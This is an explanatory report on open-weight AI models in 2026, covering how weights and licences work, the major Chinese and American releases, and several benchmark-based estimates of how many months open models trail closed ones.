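# Open-weight AI models: who pays for them, and will they stay behind the frontier?

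## What is an open-weight model, and who releases them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model's parameters stay on the servers of its developer or a partner, and outsiders can use it only through an app or a paid software interface (an API). Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are closed. Most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from China, and they trail the best closed models by some months. Training such a model is expensive and downloads bring in almost no money, so it is unclear why companies keep releasing them or whether they will continue.

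### Weights, training and inference

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, puts the lists through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to billions or trillions of dials. "Parameters" means nearly the same thing, and developers usually state a model's size in parameters.

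Training sets the weights, which start out random. The developer feeds in a stretch of text, and the model gives the true next token some probability p. The error on that token, the loss L, is −log p: close to zero if the model was confident and right, large if it gave the true token little chance. For every weight w, an algorithm works out how L would change if w rose slightly, then moves w a small step in whichever direction lowers L:

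w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The developer repeats this over an enormous body of data. The American start-up Thinking Machines Lab used 45 trillion tokens for its first model (*Inkling*, 2026). The developer then trains the model further, typically with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks such as fixing a bug. The result is a set of very large files.

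Inference means running the finished model. The weights stay fixed while the model computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. This takes far less hardware than training, which anyone who downloads the weights can skip. The French company Mistral trained its Mistral Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia processors, but running it requires eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on a German AI news site.

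Eight data-centre processors are still beyond most households. Nearly all the large models of 2026 use a design called a mixture of experts, which activates only some of the weights for each token. V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek (2026), has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion of them when reading input and 16 billion when writing output. This reduces computation but not storage, because any weight may be needed for the next token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at the usual two bytes per weight. Rounding each weight to half a byte loses some accuracy but reduces the total to 1.4 terabytes. 问舟 (2026) points out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that this is still far too much for a single consumer machine.

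Some large models can run on desktop computers, though expensive ones. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the 816-billion-parameter model on two linked Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. That is enough memory to store the model at one byte per parameter, but not at two.

### What a download allows

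The developer of a closed model can log what customers send and receive, refuse requests, raise the price, close accounts or replace the model. Someone who has the weights can run the model on a machine with no internet connection, so nobody else sees the data. This matters to organisations with rules about where their data may go. Mistral quotes the US contractor Booz Allen, which tested Large 4 and mentioned clients with strict data-residency requirements.

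A company with its own copy of the weights can also keep using a model after the developer withdraws it. In September 2026 DeepSeek began to phase out its V4-Pro, and from 14 September it routed all V4-Pro requests to V4.1 Flash. Companies that had built products around V4-Pro's particular behavior, and used it through DeepSeek's service, got a different model that day.

Anyone who has the weights can also continue the model's training on private data (fine-tuning) or compress the model to fit cheaper hardware. They can study the calculations inside it, which researchers with only API access cannot do. Some closed services sell fine-tuning too, but the developer sets limits and can enforce them. Nobody enforces limits on a private copy, so its owner can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

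Most users of open-weight models get access through a hosting provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and charges for its use. Muse Spark Open was available through seven such providers on the day of its release. To the user, this feels much like a closed service, except that a customer who dislikes one provider can get the same model from another. Downloading a model and running it yourself is a good deal of work. In a developer survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure or computing, named by 27% of 1,411 respondents. Only 17% thought the models themselves were not good enough.

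### Degrees of openness

Companies and journalists often call any model with downloadable weights "open source", sometimes before the weights are available. ChinaTechNews published *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* on 15 August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai was still withholding the weights. Separating four arrangements is more useful.

The most restrictive way to offer a model is as a closed service. The next is to publish the weights under a licence with conditions, which vary widely. Mistral lets anyone use, alter and pass on Large 4, even commercially, but a company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement for any commercial use. KIberblick notes that this restriction applies when customers have "meaningful control over the inputs", and that the licence does not define how much control that is. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3,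 the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, requires a separate agreement only from corporate groups with revenue of $20 million or more. It also requires very large products to display the model's name. A company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must go through a security review if it wants to offer Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). These clauses mostly don't affect ordinary users, and are aimed at cloud companies and other hosts that could sell the model in competition with its developer.

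A permissive licence drops such conditions. DeepSeek publishes V4.1 Flash under the MIT licence, a short standard text that allows nearly any use, including resale, as long as the copyright notice stays attached. Apache 2.0 is similar and adds terms on patents.

A full release goes further and includes the training data and code, so that others can study how the model was made and try to rebuild it. Such releases are rare, but a public consortium in Switzerland did this with a national model that it trained on public supercomputers. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI that asks developers for detailed information about their training data. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none provided the detail the definition calls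 for. The requirement was not especially strict. According to an earlier Mozilla comment on the definition, its drafters accepted that sharing full training datasets is hard in practice and avoided disqualifying developers solely for not sharing them.

A user therefore learns little from a permissive licence about how a developer made the model. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence that the Open Source Initiative has approved, but the initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that this does not make them open-source AI. A 2025 report from the Linux Foundation likens weights published alone to compiled binaries, the machine-readable form of a program that people can run but not easily read. The comparison is slightly harsh, since fine-tuning a model is much easier than altering a compiled program, but it captures the main loss, which is that users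 cannot fully examine how the model was made. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Krywko that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

A release is permanent in practice, whatever the licence. A developer can delete its own download page, but it cannot delete or update copies that others have already made. Mistral plans to tighten Large 4's safeguards against hacking over the coming months, but KIberblick notes that people who run the weights themselves will get those improvements only if they install a new version.

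### From Llama to Ergo

Meta did much to popularise open-weight language models when it released Llama in 2023. For a while, the best-known open-weight family came from an American company that was among the richest in the world. That changed in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The research group Epoch AI judged at the time that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at one thirtieth of the cost (its work on the subject is listed under *Open-weight models*).

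By 2026, releasing open weights was close to official policy in China. President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 17 July and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August, DeepSeek with V4.1 Flash in September and Moonshot again with K3.1 Pro in October. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, Mozilla reports. But OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare models before choosing, and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly. The Open Source Initiative puts open models' share of usage at 20%, measured in tokens.

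Large American companies kept their best models closed, but OpenAI and Google also offered open-weight families. Thinking Machines Lab joined them in July 2026 with Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters. The chip maker Nvidia had its Nemotron family, and on 30 July Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) used Nemotron 3 Ultra as a point of comparison.

A bigger change came on 15 October, when Meta, which had moved to closed models after Llama, released Muse Spark Open. The licence has conditions, as Chen (2026) reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. On 1 December, Amazon's cloud division released Ergo. Amazon already hosted more than 100 open-weight models, but Ergo was the first it had built from scratch, according to Gillin (2026) in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*.

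### The leading models in December 2026

Several of these developers now sell access to a model before they publish its weights. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights on 28 August. It had held them back because the model had become better at finding security holes than the company intended (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Mistral Large 4 spent 23 days as a preview. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026) and released the weights on 5 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab has made the delay a policy. It announced a closed launch of Inkling 2 Small on 5 November, with the weights to come a week later, after outside safety testing (Thinking Machines Lab, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). A model can therefore be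 two or three weeks old when it becomes open-weight, which is a noticeable fraction of a lag behind the frontier measured in months.

The dates below are when the weights were released, except where marked. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro under its own licence, which is named after the model, according to the company's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the download site Hugging Face.

| Model | Developer, country | Parameters (active per token) | Weights released | Licence | Source |
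|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 2.8 trillion (about 104 billion) | 5 Nov 2026 | Moonshot's own | TechNode; Moonshot AI |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | about 750 billion | 28 Aug 2026 | Z.ai's own; security review for the largest hosts | ChinaTechNews; KIberblick; IT之家 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 552 billion (8 billion input, 16 billion output) | 10 Sept 2026 | MIT | DeepSeek; DeepSeek |
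| Amazon Ergo | Amazon, US | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | 1 Dec 2026 | Amazon's own; free, with a policy on acceptable use | Gillin |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | about 1 trillion (49 billion) | 29 Oct 2026 | Modified MIT; hosts need an agreement | KIberblick |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 816 billion (42 billion) | 15 Oct 2026 | Meta's own; free for many developers | Meta |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab, US | 594 billion (17 billion) | Closed launch 5 Nov 2026; weights planned for the following week | Apache 2.0 (planned) | Thinking Machines Lab |
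| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | — | by 30 July 2026 | — | Thinking Machines Lab |

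## How far behind are open-weight models on published tests?

In 2026 the best open-weight models matched scores that closed models had reached two to seven months earlier. The range is wide partly because releases varied in quality, and partly because analysts use different tests and count the months differently.

### Lag and score gap

The lag is the time between the date a closed model first reached a score and the date an open-weight model matched it. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. If F(t) is the best closed score available on date t, and W(t) is the best open-weight score, then:

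score gap on date t = F(t) − W(t)

lag on date t = t − (the first date on which F was at least W(t))

On a graph with time running to the right and scores running upwards, F is a staircase. It stays flat until somebody releases a better closed model, then rises in one step. An open-weight model is a dot below the staircase. The score gap is the distance from the dot straight up to the stairs. The lag is the distance straight back to the left, to the step where closed models first reached that height. An invented example shows how these distances can move in opposite directions:

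| Month | Release | Lag afterwards | Score gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closed model scores 100 | — | — |
| 6 | Closed model scores 104 | — | — |
| 7 | Open-weight model scores 100 | 7 months | 4 points |
| 8 | Closed model scores 120 | 8 months | 20 points |
| 9 | Open-weight model scores 104 | 3 months | 16 points |

Between months 7 and 9, the lag falls from seven months to three, while the score gap grows from 4 points to 16. The open-weight developer quickly matched a small improvement, but a closed developer had just made a large one. Conversely, when closed developers release nothing better for a while, open-weight models can narrow the score gap while the lag stays long.

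Real data can look much like month 9. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

A single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) is useful for comparing models only for a while, because early models all score close to zero and later ones all score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles item response theory, a technique from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who took different exams.

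The index gives every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so it should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Climbing from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well only if their ECI is near 145.

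Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large grid of models' benchmark scores, many of whose cells are empty. It can compare an old model with a new one even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models have scores on benchmarks from both sets. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, so some important models don't have one.

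Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. The scale has no natural zero, so only differences between models are meaningful. In theory, a ten-point difference represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Scores also shift slightly whenever new data come in. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in the May 2026 table and 151.0 in the September one, so it is safest to compare models within a single version of the table.

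The index also has the weaknesses of the tests it uses. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. If so, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

### Three months, then four

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023, with an average score gap of about 7 points. Its detailed result for the lag was 3.5 months, though the 90% confidence interval ran from just 1.1 months up to 5.3. The interval for the score gap was 0 to 14 points. These intervals are wide because the gap varied so much. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

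In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months and 8 points behind, with an interval of 7 to 11 points. This time it took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. It then averaged the results.

These two estimates are weak evidence of any trend. The later one puts open-weight models a month further behind, but the method had changed, and four months is well inside the earlier interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

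The measured lag also depends on how Epoch AI defines "significantly better". To estimate the uncertainty in its scores, Epoch AI drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the index for each sample. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed model in as few as 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

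### One model's lag, worked through

Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. In Epoch AI's May table, the first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45 and came out on 18 November 2025, 153 days (five months) earlier.

No earlier closed model with an ECI score reached 151.6. The closest were GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, at 150.21 and GPT-5 at 150.00. A few closed models from that period have no ECI score, including Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google released on 1 August 2025. If it would have scored 151.6 or more, the true lag was 262 days.

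The lag is also sensitive to small changes in the score. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would only have matched GPT-5, and its lag would have been 256 days. If it had scored 2 points higher, it would have passed Gemini 3 Pro and matched GPT-5.2, and its lag would have been 130 days. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for the model runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so errors of this size are possible. The lag of any single model is therefore much less certain than a figure like "153 days" suggests.

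On 20 April the score gap was 6.1 points, measured against GPT-5.4 Pro's 157.73. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35. The score gap widened to 7.8 points, while the time lag grew by three days.

### Why 8 points can mean four months or seven

Epoch AI also found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. At that rate, gaining 8 points should take 8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months, but the average lag for the same months of 2026 was reportedly four months.

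Most of the difference comes from the 5% rule. Dropping it adds two months, in which the frontier typically rises by about 2.3 points, so the rule effectively lets an open-weight model score roughly that much lower and still count as matching the frontier. The remaining month is within the uncertainty, since a score gap of 7 points, the bottom of the interval, corresponds to six months, and 11 points corresponds to more than nine. The division also assumes that the frontier rises steadily, but it moves in steps.

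Six months is the better figure for early 2026 if the question is how long open-weight models take to reach the same score as closed models. Four months is roughly how long it took until the data could no longer show that the closed model was ahead.

### The sawtooth

The newest measurements use a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Raschka (2026) chose it for *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index from version to version. For each major open-weight release, Raschka measured the time from the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to the day the open weights became public.

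Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before the Kimi weights came out. (Raschka dates their release to 4 November, TechNode to 5 November.) By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight release. Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December and 177 days behind on 3 December. Claude Fable 5.2 led on that date with 368. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached all these scores earlier with models they kept private.

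Plotted over time, the lag looks like the teeth of a saw. It grows by one day every day and drops only when an open-weight model reaches a higher step of the closed staircase. The ECI scores from May 2026 contain a clear example:

| Date in 2026 | Best open-weight position | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 comes out at 148.2, a level GPT-5 had passed in August 2025 | 173 days |
| 19 April | No open-weight model has yet reached GPT-5's 150.0 | 255 days |
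| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 comes out at 151.6 | 153 days |
| 28 May | Kimi K2.6 still leads | 191 days |

The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model is released, then grows until another release lowers it. If open-weight models are R days behind on release day and a release that lowers the lag comes every P days, the average lag is about R + P/2. This is one reason why Raschka's 64 days is so much shorter than Epoch AI's averages, which include the days between releases.

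Kimi K3.1 Pro launched as a closed service 12 days before its weights came out. Using the launch date would reduce its lag from 64 days to 52. But the weights' release is the right date for an open-weight model, because people could not run the model themselves until then.

### Different indexes, different trends

On the day it launched, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On the Progress Index, Kimi was only level with Fable 5.1.

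Some disagreements are far larger. The table below compares the release-day lags that yaroslavvb calculated from the Intelligence Index with lags for the same models based on the September 2026 version of the ECI. In both columns, a model counts as having caught up with a score only if it equals or exceeds that score.

| Open-weight model | Lag on the Intelligence Index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
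| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 9.8 months | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |

Open-weight models seem to have gained a great deal of ground since 2024 on the Intelligence Index, but the ECI scores of these three models suggest the opposite. Uncertainty in the scores explains only part of this difference, since V4-Pro would have been about five months behind even at the top of Epoch AI's interval. The DeepSeek V3 figure is probably the least reliable in the table. yaroslavvb applied the current version of the Intelligence Index, which has very hard tests, to old models, and warns that the ranking of models from 2023 is noisy because they all score so low. A small error in those scores could move the matching date by months.

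Raschka's release-day lags show no steady trend either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. Anyone who claims the gap has narrowed or widened should therefore say which index they used.

### Measuring the lag in task length

The research group METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes skilled people. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results, since models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts its chance of success at 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a person two hours, not that it can work for two hours.

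Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind. The time horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months it grew by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so an open-weight model 4.4 months behind it would have a horizon of just under 7 hours.

Mozilla concludes that open-weight and closed models can both do tasks of under eight hours, that neither can do tasks of more than twelve, and that closed models have the advantage in between. These cutoffs are too sharp, because a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon and will complete some longer ones. Closed models should have a somewhat better chance over a wide range of lengths, including tasks well under eight hours.

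The fit also gives open-weight models a shorter doubling time, 3.9 months against 5.5. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up within a year. Mozilla describes the calculation as a simplified reproduction.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. By this rough conversion, a factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, or 4 points, which is half the average score gap Epoch AI found for early 2026. Either open-weight models do relatively well on METR's tasks or the conversion no longer holds.

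### Positions on the ECI in September 2026

Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, in Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026. The table compares it with four open-weight models. The last column shows how much time had passed by 1 September since a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score.

| Model | Developer | ECI | 90% interval | Lag on 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | — |
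| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 | 9 months |
| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines Lab | 150.2 | 147.2–151.9 | 11 months |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 143.1 | 141.1–144.8 | 17 months |

Most statements about the lag of open-weight models refer only to the best one, which here was Kimi K3. The two American models were nearly a year or more behind, so a company that could not use Chinese models faced a much longer lag.

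Kimi K3 was 5 points behind Claude Fable 5, compared with a spring average of 8. But its lag was 180 days, about the same as the spring average under the strict rule. The top closed-model score had not risen since 9 June and was almost 3 points below its long-run trend. This kept the score gap small while the lag continued to grow.

Even this lag depends on which closed products count. The first to score above Kimi K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, an enhanced version of GPT-5.4 that came out in March. Without the Pro versions, the first would be GPT-5.5, which came out seven weeks later, and the lag on 1 September would be 131 days.

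## What do published tests miss?

Epoch AI suspected that open-weight developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do. If so, open-weight models should lag further behind closed ones on tests that nobody could prepare for. Several testers have now checked, and most found that they do.

### Training towards known tests

A developer can train towards a public benchmark without copying the answers. It can fail to filter the questions out of its training data, or keep whichever version of a model scores best. It can also build practice tasks that closely mimic the benchmark's. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call this an easy way to raise public scores. A held-out test, whose tasks stay private, makes all of this harder.

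An analysis made after DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026 compared results on eight private benchmarks and nine public ones, using about 110 data points in total. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measure the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The analysts date that lag to January 2025, when the open-weight model caught up, so they call the method backward-looking. If they dated lags to when the closed model crossed, recent lags would seem shorter than they are, because many thresholds that closed models crossed lately have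 no open-weight match yet and only the quickly matched ones would count.

This method tends to give longer lags than the one in the previous section. Suppose closed models reached 25% on some test ten months ago and 40% four months ago, and an open-weight model now jumps from 20% to 40%. Its lag at its own score is four months, but the analysts record both four and ten. The 8 to 10 months is therefore not directly comparable with Epoch AI's four months. The difference of about four months between private and public tests is useful because both lags were measured with the same method.

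Training towards tests probably explains only part of that difference. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and the tasks from another, ARC-AGI, have passed through closed developers' APIs. Either could have raised closed models' scores. People who run private tests often use outside hosting providers that promise not to keep the data, and a faulty set-up there lowers an open-weight model's score. All three reasoning benchmarks are private, so the analysts cannot fully separate the effect of a test's secrecy from the effect of its subject.

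A cleaner comparison comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, because it ran one model on both kinds of test. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI (2026) committed to its own set of benchmarks before it had any results, and found V4-Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. These are some of CAISI's scores, in per cent:

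| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics | Public | 96 | 99 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 90 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | Public | 74 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Public | 32 (partly estimated) | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 46 | 79 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | Private | 44 | 78 |

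V4-Pro is within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on the first three tests and more than 30 points behind on the others. One of the others is public, so secrecy alone cannot explain the pattern. Every strong model also now does well on the familiar tests.

### Long tasks

The gaps are widest on long tasks. When Amazon launched Ergo in December 2026, it published scores for thirteen models on twelve tests, including three private tests of its own. The table shows a selection (Amazon, 2026). On most of these tests, the score is the percentage of tasks a model solved on its first attempt.

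| Test | Tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Ergo (open-weight) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Public | 77.9 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| ProgramBench | Public | 24.1 | 23.5 | 63.5 | 54.8 | 10.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Public | 35.7 | 21.3 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 6.3 |
| AI SWE | Private | 58.6 | 65.4 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 55.3 |
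| Ultra Long Horizon | Private | 13.1 | 20.5 | 72.6 | 44.9 | 7.3 |

DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, barely separates strong models any more. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are only 6 points apart on it, but Fable 5.2 solves ten times as many tasks as GPT-5.5 on Ultra Long Horizon. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Fable 5.2 by 2.7 points on DeepSWE and loses to it by 59.5 points on Ultra Long Horizon, so its small lead on DeepSWE is weak evidence that it has caught up. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi also ranked above GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at launch. On Amazon's long tasks, however, GPT-6 Astra scores more than three times as high as Kimi.

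A small difference in reliability at each step can become so large over a long task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, of such tasks. A model that gets each step right 99.7% of the time finishes 74%. On a task of five steps, the same two models finish 90% and 99%. This is only an illustration, because real models notice and repair some of their mistakes, but it produces roughly the pattern in Amazon's table.

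The 59.5-point gap also represents a delay of months rather than years. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 and scores only 7.3 on Ultra Long Horizon, less than Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in early November. Unless another closed model was well ahead of GPT-5.5 in April, Kimi's lag on this test is under seven months. Closed models improved enormously on long tasks during those months, so an open-weight model at the level of early summer looks very weak beside them.

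Amazon, which competes with Moonshot, ran most of these tests itself. Amazon's Ergo comes first among open-weight models on all three of the company's private tests, while Moonshot's Kimi comes first on eight of the nine public ones. Some of Kimi's public scores may be higher because it was trained towards those tests. Amazon's tests may also favour Ergo, since the tasks come from Amazon's own businesses and Ergo's developers know what such work looks like, even though they kept the test data out of training. The ranking of Ergo above Kimi is therefore doubtful. These problems matter less for the gap between Kimi and the closed models, which is 39 points on ProgramBench, a public test.

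British government tests of hacking ability show a similar pattern. UK AISI, the country's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow tasks and seven months behind on long simulated attacks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, took this as a sign that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so this is a competitor's opinion. A newer result is more favourable to open-weight models. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched a closed model from June on a new set of long attacks, a lag of about five months.

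### Each benchmark belongs to a period

Developers work on each new benchmark until everyone scores well, so Cloutier and colleagues argue that a single set of tests cannot measure the gap over several years. They divide the history of language models into three periods and give each its own benchmarks. Within a period, they rescale every benchmark so that the best result is 100, then average the scores.

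In each period, a closed lab releases a new kind of model and other labs work out how it was made. In the first period, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9. Llama 3.1 405B became the first open-weight model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024. The second period began that September with the reasoning model o1-preview, which an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched after 8.5 months. The third period is about agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

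The article concludes that catching up takes half as long in each period, but it bases this trend on only three periods, and six months is well over half of 8.5. It also measures how long it takes to match the model that opened each period, which is easier than matching the best closed model of the moment. By the time the new R1 matched o1-preview, OpenAI and Google had moved on to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 17-benchmark analysis found the opposite trend on both private and public tests, with the lag shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and growing afterwards. The two results are compatible, since laboratories may be copying each breakthrough faster while the frontier also advances faster.

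The argument about periods is more convincing than the trend. If it is right, open-weight models will look best on ageing tests, and DeepSWE fits this well. Cloutier and colleagues chose it in August 2026 as one of four tests for the agent period, favouring newer benchmarks that models were less likely to have memorised. By December the leading models had similar scores on it. Unusual tests can also show a longer lag. Epoch AI tested whether models could reason about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, a skill that few developers are likely to train for, and found open-weight models about seven months behind.

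### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Since the choice of tests matters so much, a broad set run by one tester under fixed conditions is more informative than a list of developers' own scores. CAISI ran such a set on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. It ran the downloaded weights on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that its setup worked. On tasks that required tools, it gave every model the same simple agent program and a fixed token budget.

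CAISI combined 15 benchmarks and 35 models into a single scale. The scale uses the ECI's formula without the slope, so it assumes that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In May, V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the odds for GPT-5.5 were about 14 times as high. If V4-Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it 93% of the time.

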